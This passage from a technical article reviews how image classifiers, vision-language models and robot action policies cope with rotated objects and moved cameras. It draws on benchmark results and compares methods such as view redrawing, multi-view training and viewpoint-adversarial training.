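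The models could still recognise some objects from accidental views, perhaps because colour, surface and background gave clues. The study did not ask people to name the objects in these views, so we don't know how much better a person would do.

LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that uses CLIP to process images, also misidentified objects in accidental and uncommon views. It described a dresser in an accidental view as a book, and a mattress in an uncommon view as a computer.

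### Naming an object and judging its rotation

Researchers have tested newer models on related tasks, such as telling whether a photograph is upside down or estimating how far an object has turned. Poor results on these tasks don't show that a model can't name rotated objects. If a classifier gave the right label at every angle, its answer would carry no information about the angle.

In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) rotated whole photographs anticlockwise and asked models to choose the angle from four options. The table shows the results for 50 photographs.

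| Viewer | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |

The human scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers discarded photographs that at least two of their three evaluators had misjudged and then used the same evaluators' answers as the human baseline. But the gap between people and models is far too large for this to explain.

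GPT-5's accuracy on the two sideways positions averages 50%, which is what a model would score if it always noticed that the picture was on its side and then guessed which way it was turned. GPT-4o's errors fit this account, since it mostly confused 90° with 270°. Such a model has trouble telling left turns from right turns, but it doesn't need to tell them apart to recognise a mug lying on its side.

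Asking the models to reason in writing before answering did not reliably help. It raised GPT-5's accuracy at 90° from 41% to 53% but lowered o3's from 45% to 36%. Written reasoning is therefore not a simple equivalent of the extra time that helped people name rotated objects, although the people and the models did different tasks.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, tested 12 vision-language models on 2,109 questions about 73 household products. Their test, OR-Bench, uses views of each product at 5° steps around a turntable, so the exact angle between any two views is known. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, the model with the highest overall score:

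| Task | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the object has turned | 97.9% | 100% |
| Say whether the turn is small, medium or large | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| Say whether the turn is below, equal to or above 90° | 40.3% | 93.3% |
| Choose the exact angle from nine options | 34.6% | 56.5% |
| Choose the view that would follow a given turn | 37.5% | 87.2% |

Guessing would give 33.3% on the second and third tasks and 11.1% on the fourth. So GPT-5.4 could tell that an object had turned, but it was not much better than chance at estimating how far. People also got many exact angles wrong, but they usually chose a nearby one, such as 45° instead of 30°.

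Three smaller open-weight models answered 0°, 90° or 180° to the exact-angle question at least 92% of the time, and this hardly changed when the researchers removed the images. With images, the models scored 22.2% to 24.7%. A model that answered 0° whenever the object had not moved and 90° in every other case would get two of the nine angles right, or 22.2%. The scores are about what we would expect from models that can tell whether an object has turned but not by how much.

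A simple classifier trained on the models' internal features distinguished small, medium and large turns better than the models themselves did. Wang and colleagues used a small decoder to extract this information and gave it to Qwen3-VL-8B as text, which raised the model's accuracy on that task from 40.7% to 66.7%. A model can therefore answer a question about rotation wrongly because of how it turns its features into words, even when those features contain useful information about the angle.

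OR-Bench rotates products only about the vertical axis, so they stay upright. Even a perfect score would not show that a model can recognise a fallen object.

*Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (Hayashi and Hirata, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on a task that does involve other rotations. The model had to pick which of three stacks of cubes could not be a rotated copy of a fourth. It was right 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and about 79% for people in an earlier study. Software that let the model rotate the stacks step by step raised its accuracy to at most 62.5%. When it could instead reset all the stacks to standard orientations, so that matching stacks looked the same, its accuracy reached 97.5%.

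GPT-5.2 could therefore compare the shapes once they faced the same way, but had trouble matching them across a rotation. Naming a mug may be easier because its handle is a distinctive part, which plain cubes lack. If the handle is visible, a model can identify the mug without working out how it has turned.

None of these three tests measures whether a model can name a rotated object. The test by Ollikka and Abbas does, but the vision-language models it covers date from 2024 or earlier, so its scores don't show how well a model released in 2026 names fallen objects. The high ObjectNet scores of 2025 are encouraging, but they come from a mixture of ordinary and unusual poses.

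A developer choosing a current model therefore has to test it on the task the product will perform. A robot that only sorts dishes into bins has to name an overturned mug but doesn't need its angle. If the robot also has to set the mug upright, it needs the orientation, and a model that can't tell a 60° turn from a 120° turn would be a poor choice for that step even if it named every mug correctly.

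## Robot policies tested from new camera positions

A classifier trained without images of overturned mugs may mislabel one, and a robot with a similar gap in its training can reach for the wrong place. Robots increasingly use vision-language-action policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers often train these policies with fixed cameras. If someone later bumps or remounts a camera, the pose of every object relative to that camera changes, even though nothing on the table has moved.

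### How a policy learns one camera's geometry

Developers train these policies on demonstrations. Typically, a person steers the arm through a task while cameras film it. For each moment, the recording contains the image I, the arm's own position s, the instruction L and the movement a that the arm made next. The movement usually consists of seven numbers: three for how far the gripper shifts, three for how it turns and one for how far it opens. In a simple version of the training, a program adjusts the policy f to reduce the sum of

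‖f(I, s, L) − a‖²

over all recorded moments, so that the policy's movements come to match the demonstrated ones.

The image shows where things are relative to the camera, but the movement a uses directions fixed to the robot's base. One equation connects the two:

position relative to base = C × position relative to camera + t

Here C is the rotation between the camera's axes and the base's axes, and t is the camera's position relative to the base. The policy receives neither, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*. If the camera stays fixed throughout the demonstrations, C and t are constants, and the policy can lower its loss by encoding them in its parameters. In a simulator, Li and colleagues trained a policy called π0 with a single camera. It completed 65.3% of tasks from that view, but only 6.3% after they rotated the camera by 15°, although the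 whole scene was still visible.

### Where the arm goes when the camera moves

Suppose a mug stands 50 cm straight ahead of the robot's base. Someone moves the camera 15° anticlockwise around the base, as seen from above, and keeps it pointing at the base. Apart from background and lighting, the new image is what the old camera would have recorded if the robot, table and mug had all turned 15° clockwise. In the demonstrations, a mug that appeared where this one now does in the image stood 12.9 cm to the right (50 × sin 15°) and 48.3 cm ahead (50 × cos 15°). A policy that has memorised the table position for each image position will therefore reach for a point 13.1 cm from the mug.

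For an object at distance d from the base and a camera moved by an angle θ, the error is

2d × sin(θ/2)

At 50 cm, this is 4.4 cm for 5°, 8.7 cm for 10° and 13.1 cm for 15°. If the gripper opens 8 cm and the mug is 7 cm wide, the gripper has half a centimetre of clearance on each side. A 5° error would bring one finger down inside the mug, and a 15° error would make the gripper miss the mug entirely.

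This example assumes that the policy chooses its target once, but real policies take new images as the arm moves, so they can correct errors. Suppose the policy correctly estimates that the mug is 20 cm from the gripper, but moves the gripper 15° off course. After 20 cm, the gripper is 5.2 cm from the mug. With the same 15° error, a second move brings it within 1.4 cm and a third within 0.4 cm. A policy that worked this way would cope with a 15° change fairly well. The fall to 6.3% therefore suggests that misjudged directions were not π0's only problem. It may also have relied on memorised positions or failed to interpret the unfamiliar view.

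### The seven factors in LIBERO-Plus

The most detailed test of this problem builds on LIBERO, a set of 40 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Policies often score above 90% on LIBERO, whose standard tests closely resemble the training demonstrations. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) tested ten policies while changing seven factors one at a time. The table gives the range of success rates across the policies and the average drop from their standard scores.

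| Factor | What changed | Success rates | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance up to doubled, position moved within cones of 15° to 75°, direction turned by 2° to 10° | 0.3% to 66.4% | 62 points |
| Robot's start pose | Joint angles of the arm before it moves | 4.1% to 50.3% | 60 points |
| Sensor noise | Blur, fog and distortion | 12.2% to 79.4% | 40 points |
| Layout | Extra objects, or the target in a new pose | 31.6% to 77.1% | 30 points |
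| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 4.4% to 91.6% | 30 points |
| Instruction | Reworded text | 26.8% to 83.6% | 25 points |
| Background | Textures of the room and table | 14.5% to 92.5% | 23 points |

Six of the ten policies scored above 90% on the standard tasks. When the camera changed, three of these fell below 30%: π0 (from 94.2% to 15.8%), UniVLA (from 95.2% to 4.3%) and a version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera (from 95.3% to 16.8%). The other three still succeeded 58% to 60% of the time. Fei and colleagues summarise the result as a fall from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, which describes only some of the policies. Some of the changes were also large, such as doubling the camera's distance.

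A camera on the robot's wrist makes a large difference. The standard version of OpenVLA-OFT, which has one, scored 59.7% under camera changes, while the version without it scored 16.8%. Fei and colleagues moved only the camera outside the robot and left the wrist camera mounted as it was in training. When they replaced the outside camera's image with a black frame, three policies still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of runs. A high score under camera changes therefore may not apply to a robot whose wrist camera has moved.

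The layout tests included changes to the target object's own pose. Five of the policies performed nearly as well when extra objects appeared, but success dropped considerably when the target was in a new position or orientation. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned where the target usually was instead of how to recognise it.

Fei and colleagues changed two factors at once in tests of OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per condition. The policy consistently succeeded less often than multiplying the separate effects of the two changes would predict. For most of the classifiers that Abbas and Deny tested, however, multiplying the separate effects gave a figure close to the measured accuracy.

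### When policies ignore the instruction

Rewording the instruction reduced most policies' success relatively little. To check whether this was because the policies understood language well, Fei and colleagues removed the instruction altogether. OpenVLA-OFT's success barely changed on LIBERO's object tasks, in which the robot must pick up a particular item. It fell considerably only on the tasks with many steps.

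When the instruction named a different item in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually went for the original item. If a scene always comes with the same instruction in training, a policy can lower its loss without using the text, just as it can learn to rely on a fixed camera position.

Fei and colleagues present evidence that OpenVLA-OFT ignores instructions completely on the object tasks. They write that the models tend to do this, but it doesn't hold for every policy. OpenVLA, an older policy, can't be ignoring the text, because its score fell from 76.5% to 26.8% when only the wording changed.

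### Scores from standard and varied training data

Fei and colleagues turned their tests into a public benchmark. They generated 14,000 variants of the LIBERO tasks, removed those that all or most of their baseline policies solved, and kept 10,030. They also released training data with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, instructions, noise and extra objects. If a policy was trained only on standard LIBERO data, its benchmark score measures how well it copes with changes missing from its task demonstrations. Training on the varied data makes the score a measure of how well that data prepared the policy for similar changes, so the two scores are not comparable.

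At least one strong result from 2026 clearly comes from standard data. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the policy ABot-M0 on LIBERO and tested it on LIBERO-Plus without further training. It succeeded in 96.75% of the standard runs and 80.03% of the 10,030 variants. It scored 94.92% under lighting changes but only 65.67% under camera changes. They ran each variant once, which is enough to estimate the average success rate for each factor but not to show whether the policy would succeed again on the same variant.

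Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, changed only the part of a policy that produces movements. Their policy, MCF-Proto, predicts a set of axes suited to the current movement, plans the movement along them, and then converts it to the robot's fixed directions. They report using only standard demonstrations. MCF-Proto scored 69.7% under camera changes and 98.3% under lighting changes, so camera changes remained much harder to handle.

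*ΔWAM* (2026) presents a world action model, a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. Its result is harder to classify than the first two because the paper describes the training data as "the official demonstrations", which could mean either LIBERO's standard data or the varied data released with LIBERO-Plus. It reports 87.8% overall but only 60.9% under camera changes.

| Policy | Training data | Standard tasks | Camera | Start pose | Lighting | All variants |
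|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four LIBERO task groups | Standard | 97.6% | 55.6% | 21.7% | 92.7% | 67.9% |
| ABot-M0, as tested by Ma and colleagues | Standard | 96.75% | 65.67% | 60.77% | 94.92% | 80.03% |
| MCF-Proto | Standard, as described | 97.7% | 69.7% | 66.0% | 98.3% | – |
| ΔWAM | Unclear | 98.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, retrained by Fei and colleagues | Varied | – | 92.8% | 30.3% | 94.9% | 79.5% |

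Retraining OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 varied demonstrations raised its score under camera changes from 55.6% to 92.8%. But the training cameras differed from the test cameras by only 5°, so the gain is weak evidence of how the policy would perform from camera positions far from those in training. Fei and colleagues made the data by replaying existing movements in altered scenes, which works when only the outside camera changes but not when the arm must take a new path. The data included no new start poses for the arm, and the score under start-pose changes rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

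ΔWAM's reported overall score of 87.8% also needs checking, because weighting its seven factor scores by the number of variants that Fei and colleagues list for each factor gives 82.8%. The ΔWAM paper may have used different counts, or one of its figures may be wrong. At 82.8%, ΔWAM would rank below π0.5, the strongest other model in the paper, which scored 85.7% overall. π0.5 scored only 75.4% under camera changes. For a developer who expects cameras to move, the camera score is more useful than the overall average, where higher scores on other factors can offset a low camera score.

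Scores for the same policy can differ greatly between evaluations. The *ΔWAM* paper lists two results for π0 under camera changes, 13.8% from earlier work and 61.0% from a rerun. The two overall scores it lists are 53.6% and 69.4%. A policy's name is therefore not enough to predict how it will behave, because its training data, the cameras it uses and its exact version all matter.

Camera changes also caused the largest losses for most policies on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a similar benchmark for two-armed robots. *ΔWAM* compares six policies on this benchmark, and they scored between 19.1% and 45.6% under camera changes. The ΔWAM policy scored lowest, although it succeeded in 92.2% of the standard runs.

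### Converting the new image to the old view

One fix is to correct the policy's input and leave the policy unchanged. *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses a second network to redraw the current camera images as the training cameras would have recorded them. The policy then chooses a movement from these images as usual. The second network is fast enough to run during a task, since it produces about 30 images a second and the policy needs about 10.

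Heo and colleagues tested the method on LIBERO with π0.5, moving the cameras by up to 15 cm and 60°. They compared it with retraining π0.5 on demonstrations rendered from many camera positions. The table shows outside-camera results for all LIBERO task groups, but wrist-camera results only for the tasks with many steps.

| Method | Outside camera, largest shifts | Outside camera, average | Wrist camera, average |
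|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 unchanged | 45.0% | 69.9% | 28.6% |
| π0.5 retrained on varied views | 86.2% | 87.2% | 83.1% |
| π0.5 with AnyCamVLA | 92.5% | 94.5% | 88.6% |

The wrist-camera result supports the concern about LIBERO-Plus scores that depend on the wrist camera staying in place. Heo and colleagues also report that moving the wrist camera 3 cm can halve the success rate.

Retraining has drawbacks that the table doesn't show. Success from the original camera position declined as retraining went on. When the varied views covered only one of ten tasks, success from new positions fell on the other nine, so a developer can't safely assume that retraining on varied views of one task will help with others.

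AnyCamVLA needs no new robot demonstrations, but it does need the positions of both the old and new cameras. If someone bumps the camera, the system has to measure the camera's position again. The redrawing network also can't reliably fill in surfaces that the new camera doesn't capture. Heo and colleagues warn that the method can fail when large parts of the scene are hidden, or when it has only one camera and the old view is far from the new one.

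### Training from many camera angles

Li and colleagues instead want the policy to work out the camera's position from the image. Their method, CamVLA, gives the policy two outputs: a movement relative to the camera and an estimate of the camera's pose relative to the robot's base. A movement is the difference between two positions, so t cancels out of the earlier equation:

movement relative to base = C × movement relative to camera

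If the camera is turned 15° anticlockwise and the policy outputs a movement of 10 cm to the camera's right, the gripper must move 10 × cos 15° = 9.7 cm to the robot's right and 10 × sin 15° = 2.6 cm ahead. CamVLA makes this conversion with its estimate of C. An error in the estimated rotation changes the movement, but an error in the estimated camera position t does not.

Li and colleagues used the RLBench simulator and moved the camera in a half circle around the robot. They trained on views 15° apart and tested on views between them, spaced every 5°, so no test view was more than 5° from a training view. This tests interpolation, or estimating between known points, and doesn't show what would happen if the camera moved up, tilted sideways or went outside the half circle.

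On these in-between views, CamVLA raised π0's success rate from 33.2% to 51.4%, and that of another policy, GR00T N1.7, from 28.4% to 38.4%. The plain π0 had trained on the same angles, so the gain did not come from extra views. CamVLA did better mostly because it learned more from demonstrations filmed from many sides, rather than because it interpolated better between views. On the better of the two neighbouring training views, π0 averaged 36.5% and CamVLA 54.4%, and both lost only about three points on the views in between.

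Wider gaps between training views made both policies worse:

| Angle between training views | π0 | CamVLA | CamVLA given the true camera pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 33.2% | 51.4% | 52.3% |
| 30° | 25.5% | 34.0% | 40.0% |
| 45° | 16.8% | 21.2% | 26.3% |

Even with the correct camera pose (last column), success fell by half as the gaps grew from 15° to 45°, so estimating the pose was not the main difficulty. The policy also has to recognise the objects and the arm from an unfamiliar side, which converting directions correctly doesn't help with.

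A separate experiment supports the idea that a policy can correct small errors in direction as it moves. Li and colleagues gave CamVLA the true camera rotation with random errors added. Success fell from 64.0% without errors to 58.7% with errors of 5°. But they drew a new error at each step, so the errors partly cancelled out. A camera estimate that is always wrong in the same direction could reduce success more.

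A developer can't tell from these results whether AnyCamVLA or CamVLA is better, because Heo and colleagues tested stronger policies on different tasks with two cameras, while Li and colleagues used one camera and deliberately left out the wrist view. It is easier to compare what the methods require in practice. AnyCamVLA needs the camera's position during use, and CamVLA needs demonstrations filmed from many known positions beforehand.

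### Tests on physical robots

Li and colleagues also tested CamVLA on a real arm with five household tasks, such as wiping a table and putting a cup in a bowl. They filmed the training demonstrations with five cameras, then moved three of them around the robot's base. Each figure in the table is an average over 300 runs.

| Camera moved by | π0 | π0 with CamVLA | GR00T N1.7 | GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA |
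|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63.3% | 79.0% | 64.7% | 80.7% |
| 5° | 53.3% | 68.0% | 52.0% | 72.3% |
| 10° | 39.3% | 55.3% | 35.7% | 53.0% |
| 15° | 16.0% | 29.3% | 14.7% | 33.0% |

CamVLA helped at every angle, but at 15° it still failed in about two-thirds of runs. Its average error in estimating the camera's rotation grew from 2.5° at the camera's original position to 9.4° after a 15° move. A developer could reasonably treat the method as protection against a small bump to the camera, but shouldn't expect it to work from any position.

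Heo and colleagues tested AnyCamVLA on four real tasks, including putting a lemon in a bowl. Without AnyCamVLA, π0.5 brought the gripper near the object but then failed to grasp or place it accurately, much as in the mug example. With AnyCamVLA, it succeeded about as often as it did from the training view. But they ran each task only ten times, and eight successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%. They also changed only one of the policy's two camera views. Both research groups showed robots working with handheld cameras but reported no success rates for them.

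*ΔWAM* varied the lighting, background and layout in tests on two physical robots but did not move the cameras, so those tests can't show how well a robot policy works from new camera positions.

Simulators make it possible to test 10,030 variants, but their images can differ enough from real ones to change a result. In simulation, the standard version of AnyCamVLA's redrawing network lowered π0.5's success on the tasks with many steps from 49.0% to 33.2%. After Heo and colleagues trained the network further on simulated scenes, success rose to 88.6%. On the real robot, the standard version worked without this extra training. A developer who tested that version only in simulation would have rejected a method that works on real images.

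LIBERO-Plus also counts a run as a failure whether the arm stops short of a glass or knocks it off the table. Its scores don't measure how much damage a missed grasp would do, or how often cameras move in a particular workplace. Finding out would take tests on the actual robot and records of its use. The tests would need about 250 runs at each camera position to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 79% to 68%, like the one Li and colleagues measured for π0 with CamVLA after a 5° camera move.

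## Repairing the model or restricting its use

A team that finds a pose gap can repair the model or limit the poses that reach it. The obvious repair is to retrain with images of the missing poses. Retraining can work very well on the objects in those images but hardly at all on others.

### Adding the missing poses

Alcorn and colleagues tried this repair on AlexNet. They supplemented ImageNet's training photographs with 1,300 images of each of their 30 objects, using images that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabelled. Each object got its own new label, and the researchers counted either this label or the original one as correct. They then tested the network on random poses of the same 30 objects and of seven held-out 3D models of the same kinds of object. The table gives medians across objects.

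| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 30 training objects | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Errors on the 7 held-out objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |
| Errors with a probability above 0.7, training objects | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Errors with a probability above 0.7, held-out objects | 48.2% | 33.3% |

The network had trained on renders of only one school bus, so it could learn that bus's colours and markings without learning how buses in general look from below. Alcorn and colleagues also suspect that it used the plain grey background, which only the added images had. The background alone would narrow the choice to 30 labels, and guessing among them would be right 3.3% of the time. The network's 10.8% accuracy on held-out objects is not much better.

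A team should judge a repair on objects that were not used to develop it. If the team compares five repairs on the same held-out objects and keeps the best, it needs another set of new objects for the final test, because choosing the highest of five scores favours repairs that scored well by luck. A product that will only ever handle a fixed list of objects, such as the parts of one machine, is an exception. It needs to be accurate only on those objects, but the test still needs new images of them taken in the real setting.

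The experiment also suggests that adding poses would work better if the new images had the same labels and the same variety of backgrounds as the old ones, and if each category included many different objects. Alcorn and colleagues thought that many more objects might help the network generalise, but good 3D models were too expensive for them to test this.

### What editing photographs can add

Rotating the existing photographs takes almost no effort and needs no 3D models. In the earlier example, photographs of nearly upright cars cover 0.96% of all orientations. Rotating each photograph to every angle removes the limit on in-plane rotation and raises coverage to sin 10°, or 17.4%. The remaining 82.6% are views from more than 10° above or below the car's horizontal plane. Rotating a photograph can't produce these views because they show parts of the roof or underside that the camera didn't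 record.

Flipping adds even less. A horizontal flip makes the left side of a car look like its right side, but most collections already show both. It also reverses any writing. A vertical flip is the same as a horizontal flip followed by a 180-degree rotation, so it reveals no new surfaces either.

Other edits to photographs have the same limit. Ruan and colleagues tested 40 standard classifiers on ImageNet-V+, their set of difficult viewpoints. The ones trained with AugMix or DeepAugment, which distort ordinary photographs, also did poorly. Rotating photographs is still worth doing if the camera will roll in use, unless orientation affects the label, as it does with the digits 6 and 9.

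### Training on the worst viewpoints

Viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), also by Ruan and colleagues, adds rendered views and keeps searching for the ones that the classifier handles worst. The researchers made 1,000 synthetic objects, ten for each of 100 ImageNet categories, and kept one object in each category for testing. They reconstructed every object as a neural radiance field. Training then works as follows:

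1. Start with a classifier trained on ordinary photographs of the 100 categories.
2. For each training object, search for a mixture of 15 viewpoint distributions that give the classifier a high average loss. Each of the 50 search steps draws 100 viewpoints.
3. Draw viewpoints from these distributions, render them, and mix them with ordinary photographs at a ratio of 1 to 32.
4. Adjust the classifier to lower its loss on this mixture.
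5. Continue the search for one object in each category, then return to step 3. Repeat for 60 rounds.

In one formula, the program looks for the classifier parameters W that minimise

sum over objects of max over p [average loss over p + λ × entropy of p]

The inner search finds the viewpoint distribution p that maximises the expression in brackets, much as ViewFool does. The outer step lowers the resulting loss. The search has to continue during training because a classifier that learns one bad view may still fail on another. As training went on, the distributions tended to shrink to a few similar views. To prevent this, the program takes about half of its viewpoints from distributions found for other objects of the same category.

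The table shows accuracy on ordinary photographs and on bad viewpoints of the held-out objects. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, bad views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, bad views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| Plus renders from common views | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
| Plus renders from random views | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
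| VIAT | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

Unlike the AlexNet repair, the VIAT repair carried over to new objects. VIAT used nine training objects per category instead of one, with far more realistic variety, but its test was also easier. The objects were reconstructed only from views in the upper hemisphere, so the results don't cover views from below. Ordinary accuracy barely changed, falling 0.32 points for ViT-B/16 and not at all for ResNet-50.

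Simpler methods achieve a good part of VIAT's gain. Training on renders from common views improved accuracy on bad views by 10 points for ResNet-50 and 17 for ViT-B/16, probably in part because the networks got used to the look of rendered images. Training on random views gave about half of VIAT's total gain for ResNet-50 and 71% for ViT-B/16. A team that already has 3D models could start with random views and add the search only if the remaining errors justify it.

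The gains were much smaller on real photographs. VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 35.92% to 37.39% on ObjectNet and from 64.68% to 66.04% on Common Objects in 3D. In videos of everyday objects, accuracy rose from 81.42% to 86.93% for cameras but only from 38.82% to 39.75% for chairs. These images include many ordinary views, which leave less room for improvement, but the model also made errors on them that VIAT did not fix. A model that gains 50 points on renders therefore still needs to be tested on photographs.

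*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that the search takes three minutes per object on one graphics processor, compared with eight hours for ViewFool. For 900 training objects, the first round of searching would take 45 hours instead of 7,200.

They also derive a guarantee, ViewRS, for a modified classifier that averages its answers over many slightly different viewpoints. Suppose the viewpoint changes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the top label gets an average probability of p₁, and the runner-up gets p₂. The answer then stays the same for every viewpoint change smaller than

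(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If only one angle varies, with σ = 5°, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the limit is 6.4°. The guarantee says that the answer is stable, not that it is right. Computing it also takes a 3D reconstruction of the object, so it can't protect a robot that meets a new mug and has only one photograph of it.

### Tuning a vision-language model

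A team that builds on a large pretrained model can first look for a better one. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested several image encoders, the part of a model that turns an image into features. The encoders had to mark objects in new views by comparing them with stored, labelled reference images. DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3 handled new viewpoints better than encoders trained with text, but every encoder lost accuracy. Storing more reference images helped the weaker encoders most.

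If no available model is good enough, the team can tune one. In *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) considered VIAT to require too much computation for large models, since it takes about 400 GPU hours for ResNet-50 and 1,000 objects. Their method for CLIP and similar models needs no new search for viewpoints. It uses 4.6 million captioned images of about 95,000 objects, some rendered and some taken from real videos. The researchers generated the captions with another model, supplying the name of each object because the model often misidentified objects in unusual views.

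Before each pass through the data, the program computes the image features of every view of an object and their weighted average. It then finds the five views farthest from this average and trains the model to bring them closer to it. Training keeps the usual loss for matching images with text so that the features don't become similar by losing their meaning. The program adjusts only 6.6 million added parameters in a model of 151 million.

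The table shows accuracy before and after tuning for two open CLIP-type models, a small version of OpenCLIP and a large version of MetaCLIP. The first four tests involve unusual viewpoints or poses.

| Test | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V+ | 37.1% → 59.5% | 66.4% → 75.4% |
| ImageNet-V | 54.4% → 61.9% | 77.3% → 79.3% |
| OOD-CV, unusual poses | 46.9% → 52.8% | 58.9% → 57.0% |
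| MIRO, objects from many directions | 33.0% → 35.4% | 48.1% → 46.4% |
| CIFAR-100, small everyday pictures | 75.8% → 65.0% | 84.1% → 84.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 53.6% → 45.8% | 68.9% → 64.4% |

Ruan and colleagues report that this OpenCLIP model gained an average of 9.6 points on the four viewpoint tests. It gained the most on ImageNet-V+, whose objects may not have been new to it. The tuning data includes the 1,000 synthetic objects made for VIAT, and ImageNet-V+ also shows 1,000 synthetic objects from the same 100 categories. Without ImageNet-V+, OpenCLIP's average gain is 5.3 points, and MetaCLIP's average score is half a point lower than before tuning.

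Tuning also made the small OpenCLIP model worse at other tasks, and it lost nearly 11 points on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose slightly, but the tuning data included ImageNet's training images, so a team that checked only that score would have missed the losses elsewhere. A team that tunes a model needs to retest it on every task the product uses it for.

An improved encoder doesn't necessarily improve a larger model that contains it. Ruan and colleagues put their tuned encoder into LLaVA and checked whether its captions named the right object. By the strictest criterion, the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose from 20.4% to 26.4% on ImageNet-V+, but only from 46.4% to 46.5% on real photographs of objects in unusual poses.

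Asking a vision-language model to reason before it answers takes fewer resources than tuning it. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested this on a different task, judging from images how far a job has progressed. Most models did much worse when the camera angle differed from that of the reference images. Reasoning helped weak models little. It gave strong ones such as GPT-5 only modest gains and often lowered their accuracy at the familiar angle. The performance of a small model trained for the task dropped less when the angle changed.

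### Building rotation into the network

Some networks have a rule about rotation built in instead of learning it from examples. A network is equivariant to rotation if turning the input turns the output in a matching way, and invariant if turning the input leaves the output unchanged.

Running a classifier on an image at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and averaging the four sets of probabilities makes the result invariant to quarter turns. Turning the image by 90° only changes the order of the four pictures, so the average stays the same. Rotation-equivariant networks apply the same idea inside their layers by using each learned filter at several angles. For angles between the quarter turns, this works only approximately because rotated pixels no longer line up with the grid.

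This guarantees the same answer at all four angles, but that answer may be wrong. Suppose f gives an upright mug a 95% probability of being a mug and 5% of being a bucket, but 20% and 80% at each of the other three angles. The averages are 39% for "mug" and 61% for "bucket", so the new classifier mislabels even the upright mug that f classified correctly. The developer therefore has to train the network with the averaging in place.

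A much stronger guarantee is possible for 3D input. If a network receives only the distances between points on an object's surface, its answer can't depend on the object's orientation, because rotation leaves every distance unchanged:

|Qp − Qq| = |p − q|

Here p and q are two points and Q is any rotation. The guarantee holds only if the same points are present before and after the rotation. A depth camera measures distances only to points on the side facing it, so even with depth data the input changes as the object turns.

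A network that takes a single photograph as input can't be built to be invariant to out-of-plane rotation, because no operation on images corresponds to that rotation. For example, two mugs can look identical in upright photographs from the front even if one has a plain base and the other a red one. Their photographs from below would differ, and no function can turn the same upright photograph into both of them. A network can still learn what the bases of mugs usually look like, but this requires examples and doesn't guarantee invariance.

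### Models that contain a 3D object

Another family of models stores a rough 3D shape for each category and fits it to the photograph. *NeMo* (2021) uses a mesh whose surface carries learned features instead of colours, so one mesh can match cars that differ in paint and shape. It estimates an object's pose when the category is known, and generalised to views missing from its training data.

*OOD-CV-v2* (2023) extends this to naming the object:

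1. A network turns the photograph into a grid of features.
2. For one category, the program projects that category's mesh in a trial pose and compares the projected features with those of the photograph.
3. It adjusts the pose step by step to reduce the difference.
4. It repeats this for every category and chooses the one with the smallest remaining difference.

The fitting takes longer as the number of categories grows, so *OOD-CV-v2* also describes combining it with an ordinary, less robust classifier to save time.

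*NOVUM* (2023), which stores a volume with learned features for each category, reports 99.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with 99.3% for ResNet-50. On OOD-CV, it scored 85.2%, while ResNet-50 scored 51.4% and Swin-T, the best ordinary network in the comparison, scored 64.2%. However, OOD-CV also varies shape, texture, surroundings and weather, so the 21-point lead over Swin-T does not measure the benefit for pose alone.

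These models also need pose labels. In *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025), training uses the known pose to project a box-shaped volume onto each photograph and match the features on the volume's surface to those in the image. The model then groups the thousands of surface features into fewer concepts, so that people can see which parts of the object led to a classification.

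Such a model can project its mesh exactly in any pose, including poses that no training image shows, but the features on the mesh's surface come from photographs. If no training image shows the underside of a car, that part of the mesh has no reliable features to match. We therefore expect these models to do better when an unusual pose shows familiar surfaces from a new angle than when it shows surfaces missing from the training images. The models suit a short list of rigid categories better than an open-ended one.

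### Controlling the pose or taking a second view

Changing what the camera sees is sometimes cheaper than changing the model. A chute can turn mugs upright before they reach the camera, and a rigid mount can keep the camera where it was in training. For robots whose camera has already moved, Heo and colleagues convert the new image to the old view.

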